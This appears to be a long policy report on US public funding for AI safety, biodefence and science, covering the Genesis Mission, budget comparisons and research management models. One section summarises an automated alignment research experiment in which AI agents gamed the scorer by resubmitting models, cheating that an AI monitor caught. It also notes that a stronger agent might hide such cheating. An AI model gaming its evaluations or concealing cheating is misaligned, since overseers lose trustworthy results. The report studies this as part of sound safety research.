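For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support the mission and build supercomputers, but no direct funding for Genesis. By mid-July the House had signalled that it would not provide the extra money, while the Senate was still deciding. Gil said that Genesis would last only if Congress appropriated more for science and passed a bipartisan law establishing the mission, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science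 and tech push* (2026).

### Results after one year

By late 2026 the most visible result was a set of grants for 278 projects, which the Department of Energy selected in July from over 5,000 submissions. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The number of submissions suggests that plenty of scientists could use more money for AI, although it does not show how many of the rejected projects were good.

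In October the department added 12 larger awards, worth $159 million over three years, and six smaller ones. Its first-year total was 297 projects. Most have small nine-month grants from the July round, so they would not finish before spring 2027.

The platform's progress is less clear. In February, Gil planned to show an early version that year, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. In July the department promised the winning teams access to AI models, software for AI agents and supercomputers through the platform. This suggests parts of it were ready or nearly ready, though a public demonstration would be stronger evidence. Shortly before that promise, IFP described the cloud system that would connect the platform as "to-be-built". The first annual report was due in November, but the order requires the secretary to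 send it only to the President, so the public may not see it.

It is too early to expect major discoveries. A year after Roosevelt gave final approval to the Manhattan Project, the first machines at Oak Ridge were still breaking down. But Groves at least knew that they had to produce enriched uranium.

### How much of Genesis concerns safety

The order does not mention AI safety, alignment, pandemics or biodefence. Biotechnology is one of its six priority fields, and research there could eventually help people make vaccines. The order mentions cybersecurity several times, but only in provisions for protecting the platform, its data and its users' access. For example, the department is to take "appropriate risk-based cybersecurity measures" when it adds datasets.

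The October awards have a similar emphasis. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes work on fusion, geothermal energy, rare metals, computer chips, quantum computing and particle accelerators. Two projects concern RNA and enzymes, and another would use AI to write and check software for supercomputers. None has AI safety, biodefence or cybersecurity as its stated purpose, though some of the smaller July projects may be closer to those fields.

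Gil's staff test their own security. He told FedScoop that one team uses AI to attack the system while another uses it to defend. Such work could produce methods that other organisations can use, but only if the department shares them.

Gil acknowledged that many people in the field worry about scaling up AI quickly, and he expected progress on fusion or quantum computing to win them over. A useful scientific result might persuade people that AI is worth some risk, but it would not make the AI any safer. Genesis is also meant to bring a "dramatic acceleration in AI development", so it could increase the need for safety research that it does not clearly fund.

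The biggest award in July was $60 million over three years for AI in nuclear energy. That averages $20 million a year, twice the 2026 spending limit for the government's entire AI safety centre.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the government's work on AI. It is more directly concerned with safety than the Genesis Mission, but it does not conduct research and has announced no research funding. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that it "will not function as an AI research laboratory".

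"Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. On 29 September Trump signed another order, number 14434, telling agencies to use the term in most official documents where the law allowed (STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026)). The Energy Department's phrase "Super Intelligence for science" therefore means AI for science, not superintelligence in the usual sense.

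Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* gives the backgrounds of the four leaders Trump named:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. He is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is also a lawyer.
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive.
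- Scott Kupor directs the federal personnel office and was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

They have experience in intelligence, consumer protection, defence and hiring, but none made his career in AI research. Trump did not name anyone from the Energy Department, which runs Genesis, or from the health department, which runs much of biodefence. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Similar closeness to the President helped OSRD, which could also sign research contracts.

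Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* summarises the force's charter, as reported by The Wall Street Journal. The panel will review the risks of AI and how people report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government, then recommend how agencies could respond better "under existing authorities". Agencies could carry out such recommendations without waiting for Congress. But existing authorities are a narrow basis for a large programme, which would need new appropriations, or for a regulator with new powers to block dangerous models.

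Clayton has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The work on AI risk that the force commissioned at its first meeting could become the basis for a research programme, but only if Clayton recommends one and someone funds it.

### The argument over light regulation

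The administration argues that too much oversight would help China overtake the United States. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI. On this view, companies should be free to move quickly, and the government should mostly coordinate and respond to incidents. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws, which cannot order repairs, fits this approach.

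The critics disagree about how urgent the danger is. Some researchers say people who build AI believe it could kill humans within a decade, and lawmakers in both parties have called for stronger action. Other critics accept the administration's ambitions for science but say its cuts to federal science agencies are hard to reconcile with those ambitions. These complaints lead to different remedies, since the government could restrain companies through rules or increase science budgets without doing the other.

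Competition with China is a better argument against strict rules than against funding safety research. A licensing system might delay an American model, but grants for alignment, vaccines or software repair would not stop any company from releasing one. The grants could slow companies by competing for scarce researchers and processors, but the effect would be small at anything near current budgets. The administration could therefore expand safety research considerably without abandoning its preference for light regulation.

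### What the new Congress might fund

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections (Associated Press, *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress*, MPR News, 2026). By 22 November they had won at least 258 of the 435 House seats (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026). The new House takes over on 3 January 2027.

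The cost of living, petrol prices and the war in Iran dominated the campaign, according to Scripps News' *Democrats will win control of US House, retaking control from Republicans*, so the result was not mainly a vote on AI. Hindustan Times' *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* predicts that few bills will become law, because Trump can veto them. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the Senate and 290 votes in the House, 32 more than the Democrats' 258 seats. The bills for a federal AI regulator would need Republican support or Trump's signature.

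Appropriations give Democrats more leverage, because the President also needs spending bills to keep the government open. Democrats could use these bills to add money for the AI safety centre, which receives so little that even $100 million a year would transform it. They could also restore some biodefence research, or help maintainers repair software. Congress might also fund Genesis, since AI research at the national laboratories has historically had support from both parties. IFP recommends that Congress ask the department for measurable goals and a spending plan, and increase its funding if it provides them. Congress could make some safety work a condition of that money.

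Congress had not committed to any of these possibilities by late November. The first regular budget that the new Congress will write from the beginning is for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027. The White House has already told science agencies to base their requests for that year on its priorities. If the fiscal 2027 bills are still unfinished in January, the new majority could influence those sooner.

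Democrats will also be able to issue subpoenas, which they could use to find out how much Genesis money came from other research and what the AI safety centre has learned since it stopped publishing its findings. Neither inquiry would need the President's signature. But Congress would still depend on his administration to spend any extra money for research, which it did not always do in 2025.

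## How much money would count as large-scale

A proposal to fund safety research can be larger than the Manhattan Project by one measure and far smaller by another. The project cost about $32 billion in 2025 prices over five years, but in its peak year it took a share of GDP that would now be worth about $122 billion.

### A worked example

Take a biodefence programme costing $10 billion a year, the amount that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense asked for. The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project's total at $22 billion in 2008 dollars, over five fiscal years. General prices have since risen by a factor of about 1.47, so the project's average yearly cost in 2025 dollars was

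$$\frac{\$22\text{ billion}}{5} \times 1.47 \approx \$6.5\text{ billion}.$$

By this measure the biodefence programme would be about one and a half times as large as the Manhattan Project.

The comparison by share of GDP comes out very differently. Berg and Ho equate 0.4% of American GDP with $122 billion in mid-2025, which implies a GDP of about $30.5 trillion. The programme's share would be

$$\frac{\$10\text{ billion}}{\$30{,}500\text{ billion}} \approx 0.033\%,$$

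or about a twelfth of the Manhattan Project's peak.

Most of the gap comes from economic growth. After inflation, the American economy is roughly nine times as large as it was in 1944, so the same real sum is a much smaller share of it. The rest comes from comparing an average with a peak, since the Manhattan Project spent about twice its annual average in its peak year. Its spending over five years averaged about 0.2% of GDP, still six times the biodefence programme's share.

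Even the Manhattan Project's average annual cost depends on which years one counts. Lewis's CSIS commentary put it at roughly $11 billion in 2018 dollars, probably by dividing the total by the three years it took to build the bomb. By that figure, the $10 billion programme would be smaller than the Manhattan Project even before adjusting for inflation since 2018.

### What each measure is good for

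Inflation-adjusted cost is the right measure of what a budget can buy, such as staff, buildings and equipment. Adjusting with a general price index can still mislead, because research costs can rise at a different rate from other prices. *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* found that the cost of NIH-funded research rose faster than general prices until 2012, and at a similar rate afterwards.

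Share of GDP is better for judging how much a country is giving up. A $10 billion-a-year programme would cost each American about $30 a year, while one at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about $360. Share of federal spending is more useful for judging how hard a programme will be to fit into the budget. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $10 billion would be about 0.14%, compared with peaks of 1% for the Manhattan Project and 2.2% for Apollo.

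None of these measures can show whether the money would be enough. A vaccine trial does not cost more just because the economy has grown. The commission wanted Congress to base biodefence funding on the programme's goals and the size of the threat rather than on past appropriations. That is a sensible way to decide how much protection is worth, but a bigger threat does not by itself increase the number of people who can do the research.

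### The proposals compared

The table below covers the main protective programmes and proposals that had a budget and a time period, along with the three historical programmes. Shares of GDP are yearly averages, using GDP at the time.

| Programme or proposal | Stated total | Years | Yearly cost, 2025 dollars | Share of GDP | Money provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $2.2 billion | 5 | $6.5 billion | 0.2% (peak 0.4%) | All |
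| Apollo | $19.4 billion | 14 | $10 billion | 0.2% (peak 0.4%) | All |
| Energy research, 1975–1980 | $40 billion (2008 dollars) | 6 | $10 billion | 0.1% | All |
| Kurzweil's defence programme, 2001 | $25 billion a year | No end date | $43 billion | 0.24% | None |
| Project BioShield, 2004 | $5.6 billion | 10 | $0.9 billion | 0.005% | Nearly all |
| Lewis's cyber moonshot, 2018 | $50–100 billion | 7 (assumed) | $9–18 billion | 0.03–0.07% | None |
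| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–2021 | $31 billion | About 1 | $37 billion | 0.15% | All |
| Apollo Program for Biodefense, 2021 | $100 billion | 10 | $12 billion | 0.04% | No dedicated fund |
| White House pandemic plan, 2021 | $65.3 billion | 7–10 | $8–11 billion | 0.03–0.04% | No dedicated fund |
| President's pandemic request, 2022 | $88.2 billion | 5 | $19 billion | 0.07% | None |
| President's pandemic requests, 2023 and 2024 | $20 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 0.01% | None |
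| Great Refactor, 2025 | $0.1 billion | 5 | $0.02 billion | Under 0.0001% | None by July 2026 |
| CAISI+, 2025 | $0.5–1.05 billion | 5 | $0.1–0.2 billion | Under 0.001% | Up to $10 million for the existing centre in 2026 |
| Obernolte's AI centre legislation, 2026 | $0.3 billion | 3 | $0.1 billion | 0.0003% | Not passed |

The table leaves out the proposals by Frist, NSTAC, Hammond and the US-China commission because none gave both a total and a period.

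Only Kurzweil's proposal matched the average share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Warp Speed came closest among the funded programmes, and Congress paid for it during a pandemic. The AI safety proposals in the table are hundreds of times smaller than the Manhattan Project by that measure, although people often use its name when discussing AI safety.

Lewis's estimate of 0.3% of GDP needed recalculating because it seems to compare several years' spending with a single year's GDP. He was describing investments over "a period of years", and his figures for the earlier programmes support this reading, since $12 billion a year for the seven years he gives Apollo comes to $84 billion.

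Spread over seven years, his cyber programme would cost $7 billion to $14 billion a year in 2018 dollars, or 0.03% to 0.07% of GDP. Spread over three years, it would cost $17 billion to $33 billion a year, or up to 0.16% of GDP. Either would be much easier for Congress to afford than 0.3% of GDP.

### Competing with private AI spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is about 2.4% of GDP, or six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. In 2025, at least $350 billion of the four companies' $410 billion in capital spending was for AI infrastructure, by Luong's count. If the proportion stayed the same in 2026, their AI spending alone would be about five times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

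Applying Kurzweil's dollar-for-dollar rule to these four companies would now cost more than ten times what he asked for in 2001, after adjusting for inflation. A public safety programme cannot realistically match this spending. A budget of $10 billion a year would be about 1.4% of what the companies spend.

At roughly $30,000 each, $1 billion buys about 33,000 advanced chips. An order of that size would barely affect the price, though suppliers might serve their largest customers first. The government could use priority orders to move up the queue, as it did for vaccine supplies.

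A government programme cannot use a priority order to hire researchers. AI companies can offer shares that may become very valuable, while federal agencies have to follow government pay rules. A programme could pay more through outside contractors or universities, but it would still compete with the companies for many of the same people. If it hired from the companies' own safety teams, it would mostly be relocating existing safety research rather than adding to it.

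A cheaper approach could be to use some of the computing capacity that companies are already building. If they set aside 1% of their new capacity for outside safety research, it would be worth about $7 billion a year at the 2026 rate of spending. The government could try to get this through contracts or legislation. Companies would resist giving up capacity they could sell, but Congress would not have to appropriate the full cost of separate data centres.

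### The NIH doubling

The doubling of the NIH budget is the best-studied example of a sudden increase in research funding. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* reports that the budget rose from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, a larger increase than biomedical researchers had expected. Research costs also rose, so the real increase was 66%, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an essay by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

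They found no dramatic increase in high-quality research. American biomedical publications kept growing steadily, as they had before the doubling. This is only moderate evidence of waste, because paper counts don't measure value and important results may take much longer than five years. In *Doubling Down*, Sampat (2023) judged the effects mixed and noted that NIH funding had contributed to the late-stage development of about a quarter of important drugs.

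The clearer harm came after 2003, when Congress and the President nearly froze the budget. Adjusted for general inflation, NIH spending was 6.6% lower in 2007 than in 2004. During the doubling, laboratories had hired many postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after their doctorates). *Are Graduate Students Rational?* explains that many came from abroad because American universities could not train them quickly enough. The number of permanent faculty positions did not grow to match.

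Researchers responded to the freeze by writing more applications. By 2007, successful applicants were submitting roughly two proposals for each award. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* counts about 60,000 applicants in the five years to 2003 and nearly 90,000 in the five years to 2015, while the number who received grants stayed at about 27,500. The funded share therefore fell from 46% to 31%. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* also cites the 2008 recession and the federal budget cuts of 2013 as causes, so the doubling was only one of them.

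Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, recommended smooth growth towards a chosen share of GDP, with "bridge funding" to protect laboratories from sudden changes. Their argument depends on adjustment costs, such as recruitment and training, rising faster than the rate of expansion. If these costs were proportional to the square of the number of people hired in a year, hiring 1,000 people in one year would incur five times the adjustment costs of hiring 200 a year for five years, because $1{,}000^2$ is five times $5 \times 200^2$.

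A real emergency can justify paying the extra cost. But the Congressional Research Service found that funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and 1970s energy research all rose and fell rapidly, and planners should expect the same of a new crash programme. NASA needed fewer rocket engineers once Apollo had reached the moon, but a safety programme that lost its funding after five years would probably still have work to do.

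### How many AI safety researchers there are

AI safety is a far smaller field than biomedical research. A rough count for 2025 found about 600 full-time technical researchers at organisations working on it, and another 500 people in policy and other non-technical work. In 2022 there were 300 technical researchers. The true number is probably higher, because such counts miss academics who study safety but don't belong to a specialist organisation.

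Publication counts suggest faster growth. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten major conferences. Safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to about 1,280 in 2025 (6.4%). Silva's definition covers aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, and she criticises the field for leaving out harms such as racial discrimination. *Brainrot* (2026), which used a broader definition and different conferences, counted over 2,000 safety papers in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022.

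The number of people who could contribute may therefore be much larger than 600. Many machine learning researchers can move into safety without starting a new doctorate, which makes the field more flexible than biomedicine was in 1998. However, some of the growth may only be researchers describing similar work in newly fashionable terms. The field is also reportedly short of senior people to supervise newcomers, and training more takes years.

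Biodefence could probably use $10 billion a year sooner than AI safety could. That would be less than a quarter of NIH's budget, which had passed $45 billion by 2023. A biodefence programme can also spend money on factories, stockpiles and air filters. Cybersecurity is between the two, because a programme could hire many programmers but would still depend on the few maintainers of each software project.

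### Automating some of the research

Governments could also help a small field do more by using AI for part of the research. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes using Claude models to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which teams of five AI agents were assigned to correct ten known problems in small language models. The problems included deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

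The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, started from a survey of earlier research. Each agent then repeated the same cycle for up to 48 hours:

1. It proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it, before seeing any results.
2. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
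4. A separate program scored the model, and the agent shared the result with the other four.

The score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

For example, a method that improved a model from 60% to 90% would have closed three-quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each problem using a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero for that problem. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general ability.

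The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the best method also improved performance on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. These figures exaggerate the difference because they compare the agents' best methods with average human proposals. The agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one. The humans also could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts.

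The experiment's costs are its most important result for a public budget. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the processors used for training. The human researchers were paid up to about $34,000. Neither sum covers the work of designing the tests, which people had to do before the agents could start.

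The experiment also suggests that adding more agents would bring diminishing returns. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used the same published technique. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the confirmed cases became a reported result, but a more capable agent might hide its cheating better.

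In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap on a simulated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, whereas Anthropic's normal training has many other aims, so the result does not show that Sonnet 5 could replace that training.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that researchers can already measure. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. If the results hold up, a programme could quite quickly turn money into research on problems with good tests. It would still need people to discover unfamiliar problems, design tests for them and check that the agents had not cheated.

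### An illustrative $10 billion budget

The following budget illustrates how a government might spend $10 billion on AI safety, given these limits. It covers five years, for an average of $2 billion a year, or less than 0.01% of GDP. The amounts are assumptions chosen to show the trade-offs.

| Item | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | $3.0 billion | 6,000 years of work at $500,000 each, including overheads |
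| Computing | $3.0 billion | About 50,000 processors with half the money, and power, buildings and AI services with the rest |
| Secure test facilities | $1.2 billion | Construction, physical security and protection against spies |
| Independent testing | $0.8 billion | New tests, attempts to repeat results, and outside audits |
| Training | $0.5 billion | 1,000 fellows a year at $100,000 each |
| Adoption | $0.5 billion | Helping companies and agencies use successful methods |
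| Reserve | $1.0 billion | One more year of pay for the research staff if funding stops |

The programme would start with 400 research staff and add 400 a year, reaching 2,000 in the fifth year. If the 600 existing specialists stayed in their current jobs, the field would have to grow by about 34% a year, compared with about 26% between 2022 and 2025. That would be difficult but not absurd. Spending the same five-year staff budget in a single year would require 6,000 people immediately, ten times as many specialists as were counted in 2025.

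The supply of supervisors would limit training. If each supervisor could take five fellows, the programme would need 200 supervisors a year, and senior researchers are already scarce in the field. The reserve applies Freeman and Van Reenen's advice about bridge funding, but Congress took money back from BioShield and would have to avoid doing the same here.

The computing budget looks large compared with what governments now spend on AI safety, but the four big companies would spend the same amount in about a day and a half at their 2026 rate. The programme would therefore need access to company models for research on the most powerful systems.

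### Expected benefits and costs

Whether $10 billion would be worth spending depends on how much the programme would reduce the expected harm. Let $p$ be the chance of a major AI disaster without the programme, $r$ the fraction by which the programme would reduce that chance, and $L$ the cost of the disaster. The expected benefit is

$$B = p \times r \times L.$$

For illustration, suppose the disaster would cost $16 trillion, the commission's figure for COVID-19 in the United States. The table shows the expected benefit under different assumptions:

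| Chance of disaster | Programme reduces it by 0.1% | By 1% | By 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.16 billion | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |
| 5% | $0.8 billion | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | $1.6 billion | $16 billion | $160 billion |

The programme would pay for itself in four of the nine cases. With a 5% chance of disaster, it would need to reduce that chance by 1.25%, to about 4.94%. This requirement seems low, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate how much a given amount of alignment research reduces the risk.

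A programme that also sped up AI development would be worth less. Suppose better safety methods reduced a 5% risk by 2%, for an expected benefit of $16 billion, but faster development raised it by 1%. The net benefit would be $8 billion, less than the programme's cost.

Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction would use a much higher figure for the loss. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. The programme would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by only about one in 340,000. This calculation has the same weakness as the commission's case for biodefence, because almost any programme that helped at all would pass.

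Even if the programme's total benefits exceed its cost, some of its spending may not be worthwhile. Suppose again that the $10 billion programme would bring $16 billion in benefits, and that the most promising $3 billion of work would provide three-quarters of them. That first $3 billion would bring $12 billion in benefits, but the remaining $7 billion would bring only $4 billion. Nobody can know these proportions beforehand. Sampat wanted any further growth in NIH's budget to come with experiments and evaluation, and Congress could similarly make each increase in an AI safety programme's budget depend on the previous year's results.

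## Goals, management and oversight: what the cases show

Congress can make funding depend on results only if someone has defined what counts as a result. The cases differ a lot on this. They also differ in who had to adopt the product and whether the people in charge could move money themselves.

| Programme | Recognisable result | Customer | Who could move funds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
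| Manhattan Project | A working bomb | Government | Groves | Bombs delivered |
| Apollo | A moon landing and safe return | Government | NASA, within yearly appropriations | Goal met |
| Energy research, 1975–1980 | None, since its aims conflicted | Mostly private firms | Two successive agencies, then also a corporation | Disappointing |
| VaxGen's anthrax vaccine | Doses by a deadline | Government | Officials, but only to pay on delivery | Cancelled |
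| Operation Warp Speed | An authorised vaccine | Government, then the public | A leader for each product | Vaccines delivered, early targets missed |
| Cybersecurity Moonshot | None | Companies and the public | Nobody (a director was only proposed) | Never launched |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Planted flaws found and repaired | Software maintainers | DARPA | Good test results, limited use so far |
| Genesis Mission | None overall | Mostly scientists | Energy Department, within its budget | Too early to judge |

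The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Warp Speed each aimed for a result that anyone could recognise, and each had the government as a ready customer. The Congressional Research Service notes that building for the government also meant the bomb and the moon rocket did not have to be profitable, and their builders worried little about environmental damage. Energy researchers had to satisfy private buyers on both points. The sponsors of energy research also faced complaints that officials were "picking winners and losers" among technologies.

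VaxGen's contract does not fit the pattern. It had a countable product and a government buyer, but no second supplier under contract and no payment before delivery. The authority given to project leaders fits the pattern even less well. Groves could redirect money himself, but NASA had to ask Congress for money every year, and Warp Speed divided command between a scientist and a general. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, developed it without federal money.

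Five finished programmes are too few to prove much. If the bomb, the moon landing and Warp Speed count as successes, and 1970s energy research and VaxGen as failures, an irrelevant trait shared by exactly three of the five would match the three successes one time in ten. Somebody who checked ten unrelated traits of this kind would have a $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of finding at least one perfect match.

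The sample also favours famous successes. Emergencies tend to bring money, a clear goal and strong authority together, so the effect of each can't be isolated from these cases. The criteria are more useful for finding weak points in a plan than for predicting whether it will work.

### Turning aims into tests

A government could replace the vaguest aims with goals like these. The numbers are illustrative.

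| Field | Vague aim | Testable goal |
|---|---|---|
| Biodefence | End the threat of pandemics | Have a vaccine candidate ready for human trials within 60 days of receiving an unfamiliar virus, in eight of ten surprise exercises |
| Cybersecurity | Make the internet safe | By 2032, have memory-safe code in use for half of the C and C++ code in the 500 open-source libraries that critical services use most |
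| AI | Solve alignment | Detect 90% of planted faults in unfamiliar models, with false alarms on at most 1% of clean ones |

The biodefence goal needs ten exercises because a few successes could be luck. A programme with only a 50% chance of meeting the deadline in each exercise would pass three out of three 12.5% of the time, but at least eight out of ten only about 5% of the time. Someone outside the programme should choose the viruses, since its managers would be tempted to pick families they already understood. Even a perfect score would not show whether the vaccine protects people, whether factories can make enough of it, or whether people will take it.

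For software, officials should count code that people are running. Suppose engineers rewrite 80% of the chosen code, but only 30% of the systems that use it install the new version. The rewritten share of the code in use is then $0.8 \times 0.3$, or 24%. If memory errors cause 70% of flaws and are spread evenly, this removes at most 17% of the flaws in running systems. Meeting the 50% goal would remove at most 35%. Stolen passwords, design mistakes and new errors made during translation would remain. Operators would also have to report which versions they run, and many don't know.

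In AI, the false-alarm limit matters as much as the detection rate. If 100 models in a group of 100,000 had a hidden fault, a detector that met the goal would find 90 of them but also flag 999 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be genuine. That may be acceptable if experts can investigate each alarm cheaply. The goal also leaves out repair, and detecting a fault does not tell developers how to remove it. A detector that works on planted faults could also miss those that arise by accident.

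Fixed goals can also commit a programme to the wrong work. Convergent Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, runs focused research organisations (FROs), which are small temporary teams that each try to remove one bottleneck in science. Its founders first modelled milestones on the numerical ones in DARPA's contracts. Marblestone and Gamick write in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that the right milestones were hard to predict years ahead. They now advise teams to keep a clear long-term aim, revise their near-term goals several times a year, and set points at which to decide whether to abandon the project. Congress could similarly fix the final test and let managers decide how to meet it, as long as they could not change the test when they were about to fail it.

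### A military project or a civilian agency

The Defense Department already has secure buildings, classified budgets and priority ratings for supplies, and it can transfer officers by order. But it would still need civilians. Lewis, writing for CSIS, pointed out that most of the talent for a cyber programme is outside the federal workforce, as it was for the atomic bomb. Groves was an army officer, but he depended on scientists whom other researchers respected.

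The main risk of military control is that protection becomes secondary. A department that buys weapons has obvious uses for powerful AI, and the Manhattan Project outlasted the German threat that had justified it. AI companies might also be reluctant to lend the department their best models after its dispute with Anthropic.

A civilian agency could publish more freely and work more easily with foreign researchers. Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan for a larger AI centre, CAISI+, the government would use special hiring powers, retention bonuses and senior-expert pay scales. The centre's director could call emergency meetings of senior national security officials but could not initially stop a company from running a model.

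CAISI+ would get models only if companies volunteered them. It would start building its secure facility only after the first year, so it would borrow classified computers from the Energy Department in the meantime. The federation concedes that the centre could do far less without such a facility, because some tests need a model's weights. The existing centre has no permanent leader, which is also a warning that a civilian agency with a sensible mandate can still be weak.

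### Poneman's case for the national laboratories

The Energy Department inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, Daniel Poneman, who was deputy energy secretary from 2009 to 2014, wants to use them for AI. He does not want to repeat the project itself. He thinks the analogy "breaks down rather quickly" because private companies own most of the technology and governments can no longer monopolise it.

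Companies and universities run the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories under contract, much as DuPont and Union Carbide ran the wartime plants. The laboratories' staff are not civil servants, so the laboratories have more freedom over hiring and pay than an ordinary agency. They have also protected nuclear secrets for nearly 80 years, and in 2024 they had three of the world's fastest supercomputers.

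Poneman's most useful example is the Idaho National Laboratory, which helps competing companies develop nuclear reactors. It signs strict confidentiality agreements and assigns separate teams to different companies' projects. A laboratory could study rival AI models in the same way, without Hammond's forced joint venture.

Leading AI companies would have less to gain from sharing than reactor companies do, which weakens this comparison. Reactor companies need the laboratory's expertise, while the leading AI companies have more computing power and more specialists than any national laboratory. Poneman himself notes that the department has built supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD planned new AI chips every year.

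Supervision could be another problem, since about 14,000 federal officials oversee more than 95,000 contractors, "at least theoretically", as Poneman jokes. His interest in the subject is partly commercial, as he ran a uranium enrichment company until 2023 and recommends new reactors to power AI. The Genesis Mission has since given the laboratories a large role in AI, but mainly to speed up science.

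### Programme managers who control the money

At DARPA and its imitators, one expert designs a research programme and controls its budget. *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (Institute for Progress, 2022) cites former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar, who considers this a large part of why the model works. The think tank uses her argument to support privately managed research, which it considers clearly more efficient than government research. But DARPA is a government agency, so its record suggests that who controls the budget may matter more than whether the organisation is public or private.

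ARPA-H (2026), the health version, says its managers choose a problem, assemble teams and lead the work from start to finish. The agency can use "other transaction" agreements, which are contracts that avoid many of the usual federal rules. Its director can hire outside the civil service laws and pay staff as much as the President earns, according to Government Executive (2025). It can therefore compete for AI researchers better than most agencies can, though it cannot offer shares in a company.

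GAO's *Biomedical Research* found that ARPA-H had no process for planning its workforce, even though its programme managers generally serve only three years. If all 66 of its scientific staff at the time had three-year terms, ARPA-H would need to replace about 22 a year. Short terms bring in new ideas and stop managers from protecting old projects, but they suit an 18-month contest better than alignment research that might take a decade.

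Flexible contracts also make spending harder to evaluate. GAO concluded that better contracting data would help the Defense Department judge whether its agreements work, as PubKGroup's *Reforming the Federal Contracts and Grants System* notes. And DARPA's managers cannot demand access to company models. In the AI Cyber Challenge, companies gave teams credits to use their models, which was enough to repair software but would not be enough to study how the models work.

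### Focused research organisations and X-Labs

An FRO typically has 10 to 30 full-time staff and a budget of $20 million to $50 million, and lasts three to seven years. One is developing an imaging system to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper. An FRO would suit a well-defined AI safety tool, such as a detector for planted faults, or a cheap sensor for unfamiliar viruses. A vaccine factory or a large training run would be far too large for an FRO.

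Marblestone and Gamick had worried that scientists would not give up academic freedom to join a temporary team. Recruitment was easier than they expected, except for some highly paid jobs where they compete with technology companies. An AI safety project would need to fill many jobs of that kind. Some founders also struggled to manage growing teams or make quick decisions, and raising more money halfway through a project was difficult.

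The founders of the focused research organisation (FRO) model estimate that science has 100 to 200 gaps suitable for an FRO. Filling all of them would cost $2 billion to $10 billion at the usual FRO budgets. This estimate comes from the founders' own account, written when the model was only four years old, so the account is weak evidence of long-term success.

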